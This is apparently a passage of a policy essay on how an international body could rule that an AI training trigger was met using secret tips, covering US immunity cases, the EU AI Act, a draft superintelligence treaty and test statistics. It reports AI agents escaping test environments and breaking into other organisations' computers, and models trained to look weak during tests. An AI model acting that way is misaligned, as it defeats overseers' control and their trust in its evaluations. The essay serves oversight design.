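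A trigger body could not adopt the ban on leads, since following leads is the main reason to accept tips. But it could adopt the burden of proof, which would require its investigators to show that each piece of evidence supports the finding without help from the tip. The results of a model test could meet this requirement even if the tip prompted the test. An inspector's impression that an engineer was evasive might not meet it if the inspector had read a transcript of the engineer's phone call before interviewing him.

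Justice Thurgood Marshall, who dissented, doubted that a burden of proof would protect the witness. Only the authorities can trace how they found their evidence, so a witness who suspects they used his testimony can rarely prove it. Even an honest prosecutor may not know whether one of several hundred employees followed a forbidden lead. A laboratory would have the same problem with an inspectorate that works with several intelligence services.

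### What the Iran-Contra cases required

The prosecutions that followed the Iran-Contra affair show how hard it can be to satisfy *Kastigar*. Officials in the Reagan administration had secretly sold arms to Iran and used some of the money to support rebels in Nicaragua. In 1987 Congress forced two of them, Oliver North and John Poindexter, to testify under immunity in hearings that millions watched on television. An independent counsel, a prosecutor appointed to investigate officials, was already preparing criminal cases against them.

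His staff took elaborate precautions, according to the Office of Independent Counsel's *Political Oversight and the Rule of Law*. They recorded potential witnesses' statements before the immunised testimony became public, a practice they called "canning". They also shielded the prosecutors from the testimony and told witnesses to answer only from their own knowledge.

Greene, the trial judge in Poindexter's case, checked much of this himself. *United States v. Poindexter* (Greene, 1989) reports that two prosecutors who joined late had to testify about what they had read. One of them, Dan Webb, had been busy with other cases during the hearings and could not recall what Poindexter had said. After Webb joined, colleagues removed references to the testimony from news articles before he read them. Poindexter's lawyers wanted the government to prove that the testimony had not influenced anyone's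 thinking, even unconsciously. Greene refused and asked only whether the precautions worked in practice.

North then appeared at a hearing as a possible witness against Poindexter. He said he could no longer separate his own memories from what he had heard Poindexter tell Congress. Greene thought North was lying to help a former colleague, and let him testify at the trial.

Both men were convicted, but the appeals court overturned the convictions. It held that prosecutors improperly use immunised testimony if hearing it refreshes a witness's memory. The ruling, as quoted in *United States v. Oliver L. North*, required judges to check for this witness by witness and, if necessary, line by line. A dissenting judge, Patricia Wald, pointed out that North's lawyers could not identify a single tainted answer. The independent counsel dropped North's case because meeting the new requirements would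 have been too difficult, but maintained that the reversal cast no doubt on North's guilt.

The experiments support the appeals court's suspicion, since information can influence people without their noticing. But the court's remedy had serious drawbacks, including that it let a witness friendly to the defendant block the prosecution by claiming that his memory was contaminated. A trigger body would have an easier task if it relied mainly on logs and test results, which don't change when an engineer hears about the tip. It should record its interviews before it reveals any part of the tip to the interviewees.

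### Keeping the tip away from the people who decide

A panel member who has never seen the tip does not have to disregard it. Wistrich and colleagues' first recommendation is therefore to divide the work between judges. One judge would handle settlement talks and disputes over documents, and another would decide the case. In courts without two ranks of judge, two judges could swap these roles in alternate cases. The drawback is the time it takes for both judges to learn the case.

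A trigger body could similarly let an intake team read the tips, decide whether to open an inquiry and choose the first tests. A separate panel would then rule on a file that doesn't contain the tip. If the tip leaks to the panel, the body can replace the members instead of relying on them to disregard it. American prosecutors took a similar step after guards from a private security company shot civilians in Baghdad in 2007. Witnesses before the first grand jury had read news reports that may have tainted their testimony, so the government took a redacted version of the case to a second grand jury, which indicted the guards (D.C. Circuit 2011). The courts still had to examine where the evidence came from.

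Separation works poorly if the panel can guess that there was a tip. If the body inspects laboratories only after a tip with a ratio of 5, the panel can infer from an inspection alone that the probability is 36%, not 10%. Inspecting other laboratories at random would weaken that inference. If half the inspections were random, the average probability would fall to 23%.

The intake team also controls what the panel sees. It might pass on the one alarming test and leave out the rest, or withhold evidence that favors the accused, the problem that stopped the Lubanga trial. The body therefore still needs an independent person to read the secret file, and its intake agreement should provide for one.

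That person needs an origin log, a dated record of where each piece of evidence came from. Hilton's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* describes an independent counsel who required his staff to fill in a form whenever they found new evidence or a new lead, stating what it was and where they got it. The staff also had to turn off television or radio broadcasts that came close to discussing the immunised testimony.

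For a trigger body, each entry could record:

- who supplied the item, when it arrived and who has read it
- which earlier tip or document led inspectors to look for it
- whether the inspectors had already planned the same search or test
- every test they ran as a result, including those that found nothing

The third entry is useful only if inspectors write down their plans before the tip arrives. Otherwise they can always say they would have run the test anyway. The last entry prevents the panel from mistaking one alarm in twenty tests for the result of a single test.

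A log can also help the body detect double counting, but only if providers cooperate. Two allied services may each refuse to reveal that their reports come from the same intercept. If they won't disclose their sources, the body should treat the reports as one unless a cleared official can confirm that they are independent. This prevents double counting but will sometimes understate the evidence. The log would be a valuable target for spies, so the body should store providers' names separately from the evidence and let very few people see both.

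Forensic scientists have developed another method, called sequential unmasking, for experts who will eventually need some background. The expert examines the ambiguous material first and learns the suggestive facts later. Applied to a model test, it could work like this:

1. An evaluator scores the model's answers without knowing which laboratory made it or what the tip alleged.
2. She records her conclusion and how confident she is.
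3. She receives technical background, such as how the laboratory ran the model, and records any change with a reason.
4. If she needs part of the tip to interpret the result, she receives it last. Her original score stays in the file.

The panel can then see how much the tip changed her mind. If it changed her finding from "inconclusive" to "violation", the body is using the tip as evidence and should treat it as evidence.

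Model tests create an additional problem because the result depends on how hard an evaluator tries to draw out the model's abilities. If inspectors receive a tip that a laboratory has trained its model to look weak, they should try harder than usual. But they may then find abilities that they would also find in models under the limit if they tried as hard. They should therefore use the same methods on comparison models, so that the ruling reflects a difference between the models rather than in effort.

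### The case for using a reliable tip

All these precautions help a body ignore information that may be true, so the body will leave some real violations unproven. This drawback is easier to judge over many cases than in one.

Consider 1,000 cases, with violations in 100 of them. Inspections raise an alarm for 80 of the violators and 90 of the innocent laboratories, which gives the earlier likelihood ratio of 8. Suppose there are tips against half the violators and a tenth of the innocent laboratories, a ratio of 5. Among the cases with an alarm, 40 violators and 9 innocent laboratories also have a tip against them. Under the 75% standard, a body that counts tips rules against all 49 and is right 82% of the time. A body that ignores tips rules against nobody, because only 80 of the 170 laboratories with an alarm are violators. It protects 9 innocent laboratories but lets 40 more violators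 continue, which is the worse result if the models are dangerous enough.

The calculation assumes that the panel knows how reliable the tips are, but the provider knows much more about that than the panel does, and the laboratory cannot challenge what it has not seen. The rule may also change which tips arrive. If states learn that a tip can help to prove a case, some will send weak or invented ones against foreign competitors. Suppose the panel now receives tips about 30 in every 100 innocent laboratories, instead of 10. It would then find against 27 innocent laboratories as well as the 40 violators, so only 60% of its findings would be correct. A panel that still assumed the old rate would think it was meeting its 75% standard.

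Ignoring the tip also reduces accuracy less when inspectors can continue their work. If another independent test has a likelihood ratio of 4, it raises the probability from 47% to 78% even if the tip is ignored. The accuracy objection is therefore strongest when the laboratory has destroyed its records or there is no time for another test.

Wistrich and colleagues point out that rules can exclude information for reasons other than accuracy. Some rules keep out material that tends to mislead, while others protect something else, such as a client's ability to speak freely to a lawyer. Both reasons can apply to an untested tip. The risk of error falls if the laboratory learns enough to answer the accusation, but the provider may still need secrecy to protect an informant. If the provider agrees to let the tip count as evidence, the body should use it openly, with the safeguards that courts apply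 to closed material.

When panel members have already read the tip and insist that it made no difference, the body can test this as the researchers did, by giving the same file, without the tip, to a second panel. Panels will sometimes disagree by chance, so a different result would not prove that the tip decided the first ruling. But if the second panel finds the violation unproven, the body should not rely on the first panel's assurance to impose a long halt.

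## How the EU AI Act and a draft superintelligence treaty treat tips and findings

The European Union's AI Act and a 2025 draft treaty come closest to showing how a trigger body might handle tips about AI. The Act is law, and since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to investigate and fine developers of advanced models. The draft treaty, which is only a proposal by researchers, would ban large training runs worldwide. The Act mostly treats a warning from outside the Commission as a lead, though it leaves gaps when the Commission classifies a model or acts in an emergency. The draft treaty would let the United States and China collect most of the secret information and also rule on what it proves.

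### How a warning starts an inquiry in the EU

The Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", roughly those whose capabilities or reach could cause large-scale harm. It presumes a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition, or of learning that it will. Warnings matter most when a developer has not notified the Commission, or when a model below the threshold may be just as dangerous as those above it.

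A scientific panel of 60 independent experts, whom the Commission appointed in June, can give it such warnings, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Under the European Commission's online text of *Article 90*, the panel may send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the department that enforces the rules for these models. The panel needs only "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons, and the panel may include information it gathered itself.

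An inquiry can then go through these steps:

1. The AI Office informs the AI Board, where the member states sit. It may then use its investigative powers to assess the matter.
2. It can require the developer to hand over documents and answer questions (Article 91).
3. It can test the model, or appoint experts to test it, if the answers are insufficient or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk (Article 92). The Act mentions an alert as a particular reason for such a test.
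4. If the test raises a "serious and substantiated concern", the Commission can request that the developer reduce the risk (Article 93).

The alert is a lead in this sequence, because the test has to supply the grounds for the final request. *Recital 163*, an explanatory passage of the Act, likewise describes alerts as triggering "follow-ups, such as investigations". But Article 93 also lets the European Commission restrict a model's sale or withdraw it from the market, and the article doesn't mention a test before either step.

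An intelligence service would probably not want to put a secret into an alert. At least a simple majority of the panel, or 31 of its 60 experts, must approve each alert, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), which reproduces the panel's rules. The experts come from many countries and mostly work at universities. They have signed confidentiality declarations, but few agencies would share an intercept so widely. An agency could instead approach the Commission directly, since the Commission can open an inquiry without an alert.

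The rules also let the panel correct or withdraw an alert, but they don't specify what should happen to evidence the AI Office has already collected because of it. Test results prompted by a false tip may still be accurate, so the sensible course is to keep them but tell the developer why the test took place.

### Testing a model without revealing the tip

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the Commission will conduct tests and handle cases that could lead to fines. The Commission can demand access to a model's weights and source code, and as much internal access as the developer's own employees have. It can also require the developer to switch off any logging that would track what the testers do.

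Switching off the developer's logs helps keep a lead secret. If a whistleblower has reported that a model can automate AI research, the testers can concentrate on that ability without the developer learning what they suspect. But the developer then has no record of its own with which to dispute the tests and would have to rely on the testers' records. The AI Office should therefore keep complete records and disclose them once the risk to the source has passed.

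The Commission may appoint members of the scientific panel directly as testers. Its independence rules cover ties to AI companies, such as shared ownership or recent contracts, but don't exclude an expert who voted for the alert. That expert could therefore run the test meant to check it. The panel has 60 experts, so the Commission should usually be able to choose one who took no part in the alert.

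### Whether a hidden alert could support a designation

The Commission can formally designate a model as having systemic risk. Designation is a binding finding because it requires the developer to assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and meet cybersecurity requirements, though it doesn't require anyone to stop training.

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 52*, the Commission may designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert, "on the basis of criteria set out in Annex XIII". These criteria include the computing power used in training, the results of capability tests, the number of users and the tools a model can use. The wording suggests that an alert can prompt a designation but that the criteria must justify it.

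But an alert can contain information about those criteria. Suppose a confidential source tells the panel that a model scored very highly on a test of automated research, and the panel puts the score in its alert. Article 52 doesn't forbid the Commission from counting the score towards the designation without repeating the test, in which case the alert would be used as evidence.

Whether the developer would see the alert is uncertain. The Commission's July regulation has detailed rules on access to its files, but these cover fine cases and not designations. In a fine case, access works as follows:

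- The developer can see the file only after the Commission has sent its preliminary findings. It then has at least 21 days to reply.
- It receives every document that the findings mention, with business secrets and other confidential information removed.
- A few outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom it has hired can see the other documents without redactions. They may not tell the developer what these contain.
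- In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold a document even from them, if disclosure would harm whoever submitted it more than it would help the defence.
- The right of access doesn't cover the scientific panel's correspondence or internal documents.

An alert is arguably correspondence between the panel and the AI Office, so a developer might have no right to see it. But under the European Commission's regulation, this exception doesn't stop the Commission from "disclosing and using information necessary to prove an infringement". The phrase suggests that the Commission expects to disclose whatever it uses as proof, although it doesn't quite require disclosure. If the preliminary findings mention the alert, the developer should get at least a redacted copy.

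The outside experts improve on Britain's special advocates in one respect, because the developer chooses them and can include an engineer. The engineer still can't ask the developer a question that would reveal what is in the file, but she has a week to request a version of the file that the developer may see.

A developer facing designation would have to rely on more general rights. Article 94 of the Act gives developers the procedural rights that companies have under EU product law, including the right to know the exact grounds for a decision. But Article 94 is in the part of the Act on investigations, not the part on designation, so the Commission could dispute whether it applies to designation. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also gives people the right to be heard before an authority decides against them and the right to see their file, subject to legitimate confidentiality.

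Given the rulings in Kadi's case and *ZZ*, EU judges would probably annul a designation if the developer had never learned the essence of the reasons for it. The Commission might be able to keep the alert secret if it disclosed those reasons and could support them in court. No EU court appears to have ruled on this. The safest course for the Commission would be to test the model and base the designation on the results.

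A developer that wants to challenge the original alert would also have to go to court. It can ask the Commission to reassess a designation only after six months, and only for reasons that have arisen since the decision, so evidence that the alert was wrong from the start might not qualify.

### What the EU offers people with secrets

Article 78 of the Act requires the authorities to protect confidential information, including trade secrets and source code. It limits disclosure but, unlike Rule 70 at the Yugoslavia tribunal, doesn't say that the information can be used only as a lead.

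In cases that may lead to fines, the Commission's regulation does the opposite of Rule 70. Anyone who voluntarily supplies documents for the proceedings agrees that the Commission may disclose them under its rules on access to the file. A whistleblower who hands over a memo that only three people received could be identified and get into serious trouble if the developer's side sees it. The Commission decides whether to redact the memo or, in exceptional circumstances, withhold it.

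This rule covers information that the Commission obtains for proceedings it has already opened. A tip that arrives before then may fall outside the rule, so a cautious source has some reason to come forward early. It would be better to tell sources plainly, before they hand anything over, whether they can offer a document only as a lead.

### Emergency orders

The Commission can also order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it has opened a case. It may do so on a "prima facie finding" of an infringement, meaning one that looks justified at first sight, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

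The developer would not yet have seen the file, because access begins only with the preliminary findings. A hidden alert could therefore influence the decision far more here than in a case about a fine. The article that creates the power also sets no time limit on an order, so a prohibition based on a first impression could remain in force throughout a long investigation.

CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, had objected to this power when the Commission consulted on a draft in April. Its *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026) argued that the law allows interim measures only against AI systems, such as a finished chatbot, not the underlying models. Blocking one model could disrupt the many products built on it. The association also complained that the draft gave developers no right to be heard.

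The Commission kept the power in the final version. The complaint about hearings is weaker if Article 94 applies, because EU product law requires a hearing as soon as possible after an urgent decision, followed by a prompt review. The objection about the Commission's legal authority is harder to dismiss, because the Act lets the Commission restrict or withdraw a model but doesn't expressly mention doing so provisionally, before an infringement has been established. A court may have to settle the matter.

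### How the Commission has used its powers

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that the Commission originally planned to rely on alerts during the year before its full powers took effect. But it appointed the panel only two months before that year ended, so alerts could hardly have covered the period.

Its powers began on 2 August 2026. By early September it had asked some leading developers, which it did not name, about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). It did not ask some others because it had recently been in close contact with them.

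The first difficult cases concern OpenAI and Anthropic. Over the summer, AI agents at both companies escaped their test environments. OpenAI's broke into computers at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's broke into computers at three organisations. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests. On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting about loss-of-control incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told the panel that the requests covered, among other things, whether developers run models in environments the models cannot escape.

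*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission may open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Each company could be fined up to 3% of its yearly sales.

These cases haven't tested how the Commission handles a secret tip. Both developers disclosed the incidents themselves, and the published reports don't mention a qualified alert. The Commission could therefore tell the developers exactly what it was asking about, and it can use their replies as evidence.

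The cases show a gap that would matter for a training trigger. The Act exempts research, and lawyers doubt that it covers incidents during tests, though Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could still treat these incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the EU's strongest powers apply mainly once a developer puts a model on the market, but a trigger body would have to act during training.

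Staff numbers may also limit how many leads the EU can turn into evidence. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (2026) puts the number working on AI safety at 40. A staff of that size might be tempted to rely on the panel's information instead of repeating its tests.

### The draft treaty's limits

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The researchers work at the California-based Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at all mental tasks, would probably lead to human extinction.

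An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the treaty and make its main decisions by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate inspections and collect information. The Council would appoint the Technical Body's head, and either Council member could veto the Technical Body's decisions.

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit training by what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. A limit on computation makes the finding simpler because the main dispute would be over how many operations a run used, not which test best measures a dangerous ability. Secret information would still matter, mostly for locating hidden chips.

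### From "credible information" to "credible evidence"

Three articles of the draft govern what happens when one state suspects another.

| Article | What the draft requires | Who decides | What may follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | "Credible information" about dangerous AI activities | The Council, by consensus | An inspection, with access within 24 hours |
| XI | No stated standard of proof | The Council | Closer monitoring, surrender of AI hardware, sanctions or a recommendation to take protective action |
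| XII | "Credible evidence" that someone is trying, or is about to try, to develop superintelligence in breach of the treaty | Any member state, acting on its own | Sabotage, seizure of chips or a military attack |

The change from "information" to "evidence" suggests that an attack requires more proof than an inspection. But the draft defines neither term, so in practice the difference would depend on how each government read them. Article XI provides for the only formal ruling that a state has broken the treaty, and it does not specify how sure the Council must be.

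Another clause reduces what a state must prove before it attacks. The draft assumes that unauthorised AI development beyond the treaty's limits is aimed at creating superintelligence. If a company secretly trained a large model for designing medicines, a foreign government would need credible evidence of the training run, but not of any dangerous purpose.

The attacking state must publish a statement of the attack's purpose, its target and the conditions for stopping, but the statement doesn't have to include the evidence. The Council reviews the action afterwards and can penalise a state whose attack was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed. But a later ruling could not undo the deaths or the destruction, and an attacker that sat on the Council could block the ruling.

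The developer has almost no role in this process. Article XI lets the accused state acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, but it gives the developer no right to see the accusation or reply. A government that had hidden a military project from its own regulators might not want to ask the developer for its side.

### When the same governments collect the secrets and rule on them

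The Technical Body would have no intelligence service, so it would depend on what states and whistleblowers told it. It would also have to pass everything it received, unfiltered, to the United States and China. These two states would already have the best intelligence, and they would also receive everyone else's and decide what it proved.

Suppose the United States has intercepted a conversation between the two engineers at a Chinese laboratory. If it gave the recording to the Technical Body, China would receive it too and could work out how the Americans got it. Washington would probably hold the recording back and supply only the address of a data centre. The unfiltered sharing rule would encourage the two best-informed states to share less, although Scher and colleagues want intelligence services to trust the Technical Body with their secrets.

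The draft treaty would protect whistleblowers' identities and allow disclosure only when strictly necessary. But if a Chinese engineer reported a secret training run, the body receiving the report would have to pass everything it received to China. An anonymous channel would help, but the details of a report can make an engineer easy to identify. The treaty should state whether the duty to protect identities or the duty to share information prevails.

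The Council decides by consensus, and the draft doesn't bar a member from voting on a complaint against itself. China or the United States could therefore block an inspection of its own laboratory, or a finding that it had broken the treaty. Yet the two Council members could agree to inspect another country, such as Brazil or India, and find it in breach based on intelligence it had never seen. The procedure would be weakest against the two countries where most frontier AI development takes place.

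A state that failed to get an inspection under Article X could still act alone under Article XII. A dispute between the two powers could then escalate from a blocked inspection towards sabotage or force without any independent ruling.

### Why the draft takes this approach

The researchers took the process for handling complaints largely from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives an accused state ten days to respond. They halved that period, mainly because AI develops so quickly. They hope that decisions within hours or days will persuade states to wait for a ruling before attacking.

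Their figures support the concern. They estimate that 16 Nvidia H100s, a common type of AI chip, would need two years to reach the 10^24 limit. At the same efficiency, 1,000 chips would need about 12 days, and 5,000 just over two. A state that waited five days for an explanation, then for the Council's agreement, and then another day for access could easily arrive after a large hidden site had finished its run.

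The other reason is that neither the United States nor China would trust anyone else's verification. Scher and colleagues expect both to insist on conclusions based on their own analysis, and think the treaty should interfere as little as possible with their existing intelligence work. They also note that no international body has ever had a full intelligence service of its own. A small Council can change the rules quickly when the technology changes.

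These are good reasons to let states collect their own information, and they make it unlikely that either government would accept a court with the final say. They are weaker reasons for leaving out any independent assessment of the facts. The draft already lets the Council ask the Technical Body for documents, closed technical sessions and recommendations. The treaty could make this step compulsory and have the Technical Body separate what inspectors confirmed from what a state only told it. This need not take longer than the five days the accused has to reply. The Council could still overrule the assessment, but it would know it was doing so.

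### Where capability still enters the treaty

The draft treaty mainly limits computing power, but it would also let the Technical Body pause an approved training run if monitoring showed "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", until the body considered it safe to continue. This is the closest the draft comes to a training trigger based on capabilities. It keeps tips fairly separate from findings because the pause depends on what monitors observe rather than what an informant reports.

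The draft doesn't define "worrisome", so a model that deceived its testers once in a thousand attempts might worry one official and not another. The developer also has no right to a hearing or to a date by which the pause must end.

Under Article XIII, the Technical Body may test models trained within the limits and use the results to decide whether those limits should change for everyone. If waiting would create a security risk, the Technical Body's head can lower a computing limit immediately for 30 days, after which the Council has to approve the change. A training run that a developer had planned for the next week could then become illegal because of tests on another company's model. Member states might receive only a summary of those tests. The draft gives the developer no opportunity to challenge the tests, since nobody would have accused it of anything.

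## A worked procedure for ruling that a training trigger has been met

No trigger body exists, so an invented case is the best way to check whether the safeguards from earlier cases would work together. Suppose a treaty requires developers to stop training a model once it can complete 50% of a defined set of AI research tasks without human help. As in the earlier examples, a state has intercepted a call between two engineers at a foreign laboratory and tells the trigger body in confidence. This time, one engineer says that the new model solves about six in ten tasks, and the laboratory has reported nothing. The laboratory's government, the host state, would have to enforce any halt.

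The treaty has to define the trigger precisely before any tip arrives. AI companies' safety policies are a poor model for this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve of them, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" with no measurable condition. If the treaty used similar wording, a panel could decide what "severe" meant after reading the tip.

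In the invented case, the treaty specifies the type of task, the computing budget and number of attempts for each task, and a decision rule. Under that rule, a model meets the trigger if the whole 95% confidence interval for its success rate is above 50%. States may still disagree on the facts. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) warns that even when a condition is unambiguous, there may be no evidence that all the signatories trust. Finke is discussing conditions for relaxing a limit, but the same problem arises when a body imposes one.

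### Which secrets inspectors can reproduce

How a trigger body should treat secret information depends mainly on whether inspectors can get the same fact openly.

| Secret information | An open way to get the same fact | What may have to stay closed |
|---|---|---|
| A report of a hidden computing site | Visit the site, count the chips, and check power and purchase records | How the provider found it |
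| A leaked internal test score | Test the model again | Who leaked it |
| A whistleblower's testimony | Find the logs, messages or models that the person describes | The person's name |
| A developer's trade secrets | None needed, because the developer already knows them | The details, from rivals and the public |
| Results of a hazardous biological or cyber test | Repeat the test under guard | The tasks and the answers |

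A leaked score is the easiest tip to replace. How easily a report of a computing site can be replaced depends on the site's size. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) limits its verification methods to work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months, which is hard to hide from a visitor. But much important research is far smaller. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers found about half the algorithmic improvements behind two well-known models using less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable, so inspectors may find nothing even when a tip about such a small experiment is true.

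Whistleblowers can help expose small projects even when no one has spotted a building. Scher suggests rewarding them as the US securities regulator does, with 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and offering asylum to them and their families. Rewards give people a reason to exaggerate, so a trigger body should pay only for what its inspectors confirm. To protect the source, inspectors can ask everyone on a team the same questions. They can also request a signed statement, another of Scher's measures, in which at least five employees from different divisions say that no banned research is under way. If the statement is false, the body can prove that from a document the laboratory supplied.

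Trade secrets raise a different problem because only the affected party knows them. This problem has already arisen in a voluntary review. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

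That arrangement is fair to the developer but demanding for other governments. A forum post, *We need 3rd party training run assessments*, proposes that an outside reviewer examine a developer's sensitive records and report only the conclusion. This could reassure the public that a model is safe. But a host state that has to shut down a training run, perhaps against its own interests, will want its experts to read the evidence. The developer should also not make the final decision on redactions in a binding ruling.

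### Why a capability can be tested again

The IAEA could not repeat the explosive tests that it believes Iran carried out at Marivan, so it had to rely on old documents and photographs. A model, however, is a file, and if the laboratory has kept it, inspectors can run it again and the laboratory's experts can repeat the inspectors' tests. The intercepted remark then matters much less, because a new score is better evidence of what the model can do than an engineer's summary of an old one.

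Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, list three difficulties in testing another country's model: making sure it is the correct model, protecting both sides' secrets, and having tests that work. For the first two they suggest trusted execution environments, which are sealed-off parts of a chip that run only code both sides have approved. These prevent the testers from copying the model and the laboratory from reading the test questions. Existing chips may not withstand an attack by a determined government, but Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often make up for technology that isn't ready. Here, inspectors could guard the machines during the test.

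The right file is also the one from the end of training, since a laboratory could hand over a version from before reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives figures from Kaplan that show how much capability the earlier version could hide. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137. A limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is more capable.

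### From the tip to an inquiry

The case takes 24 days to reach a ruling, and up to 14 more if the laboratory asks for a review.

| Day | What happens | Who has read the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The provider hands over a transcript on written terms | Three intake officers and an independent reader |
| 1 | The intake officers open an inquiry | The same four people |
| 2–3 | Inspectors secure the models and logs | None of the inspectors |
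| 4–10 | Testers run the tests | None of the testers |
| 11–18 | The laboratory and the host state reply | Neither of them |
| 19–24 | A panel rules | None of the panel |
| 25–38 | A second panel reviews the ruling | Only the independent reader, who reports to it |

Under the written terms, the body will use the transcript only as a lead. The terms name the four readers and an official of the provider who can consent to wider use and must answer within three days. The official refuses consent. The body accepts the transcript anyway, because the only fact it needs is a score that it can measure itself.

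The independent reader notices that the second engineer said the score dropped when they took the hints out of the questions. Because that remark could help the laboratory, the reader instructs the testers, without explaining why, to confirm that no task contains a hint. Inspectors will also ask the laboratory for all its test results with and without hints, as they would in any inspection. These steps give the laboratory the benefit of the remark without revealing the call.

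The separation has failed if anyone outside the group of four can repeat something from the transcript. It is also a bad sign if a provider keeps asking how the tests are going, because it may be waiting to offer more material if they go badly.

On the first day, the intake officers ask whether the engineers were in a position to know the score and whether the laboratory has enough chips to train such a model. Both answers are yes, so they open an inquiry. They send the same notice the body uses for random inspections, which demands every version of every large model from the past 90 days, along with test logs and computing records. A narrower request would be quicker to answer, but would reveal to the laboratory which model someone had been talking about. If the notice mentions a date or nickname that appears only in the transcript, the open file will contain secret information from the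 tip.

If the trigger body routinely inspects some laboratories at random every month, it can also order an extra inspection without accusing anyone. Scher notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention gives states a right to short-notice inspections that nobody may refuse, but no state has ever used it. Demanding such an inspection amounts to a public accusation.

The body also orders the laboratory to preserve its records and to keep its newest model out of AI research for 14 days, the length of Anthropic's voluntary waiting period. This order burdens a laboratory much less than a halt in training would, and it covers the use of the model that the treaty is mainly meant to address.

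### Tests by people who have not seen the tip

Inspectors compute a fingerprint of each model file, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single digit of the file. They match the fingerprints against the training logs, which should show when each version was created. They also ask the engineers who ran the laboratory's own tests a standard list of questions.

The testers then receive six models under code numbers. One is the laboratory's newest, two are its earlier models, and three are other developers' models known to be under the limit. All six get the same 400 tasks, computing budget and number of attempts. The body wrote the tasks months earlier and kept them sealed, so nobody chose them to fit the tip.

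Testing all six models takes more work than testing one, but testers who know which model is under suspicion may try harder with it. If the log shows that they gave one model extra attempts, or added tasks after a disappointing result, the separation has probably failed even if nobody showed them the transcript. The body should discard those results and bring in new testers.

### What a score of 58% proves

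The newest model succeeds on 58% of the tasks. How much this proves depends on how many tasks there were. If a model succeeds on a share $\hat p$ of $n$ independent tasks, the usual approximation for the 95% interval is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

For 58 successes in 100 tasks, the interval runs from about 48% to 68%. It includes 50%, so the trigger is unproven under the treaty's rule. A model that could do only half of such tasks would score 58 or better about 7% of the time. If the panel used the engineer's estimate of "about six in ten" to support the test result, its finding would depend on the tip, which the laboratory could not answer. A panel member who had read the transcript would be strongly tempted to do this, because the two figures together seem to settle the matter.

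If the model succeeds on 232 of 400 tasks, the rate is still 58%, but the interval is about 53% to 63%. A model that could do only half the tasks would score this well less than once in 1,000 tests. The panel can rule without the tip, and a member who had read it would not need it.

A longer test also catches more violations. If a model's true success rate is 58%, a 100-task test will prove that it is over the limit only about 38% of the time, while a 400-task test will do so about 90% of the time. The tasks can run in parallel on different machines, so a test with four times as many tasks may take hardly any more time. Writing another 300 tasks in advance is an easy alternative for a body tempted to rely on secret information.

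This stops working for models close to the limit.

| Success rate in the test | Tasks needed to put the whole interval above 50% |
|---|---|
| 58% | About 150 |
| 55% | About 380 |
| 52% | About 2,400 |

Few bodies could write 2,400 good research tasks. If the newest model had scored 52% on 400 tasks, the body should have left the trigger unproven and tested again a few weeks later. Models are improving quickly, so one that is really over the limit may soon be far enough over it for the body to prove it.

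Inspectors can also overestimate how much evidence they have. Running the same 100 tasks four times gives a more exact score on those 100 tasks, but it does not give 400 independent results. Using tasks that are nearly identical causes a milder form of the same problem. If the 400 tasks consist of 100 groups of four similar ones, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, they provide only about as much evidence as 160 independent tasks. The interval then widens to roughly 50% to 66%, and its lower end is barely above the limit.

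The testers must also fix the number of tasks in advance. If they looked at the result after every 100 tasks and stopped testing as soon as the interval was entirely above 50%, a model exactly at the limit would have about a 6% chance of causing a halt, instead of the intended 2.5%.

### The reply

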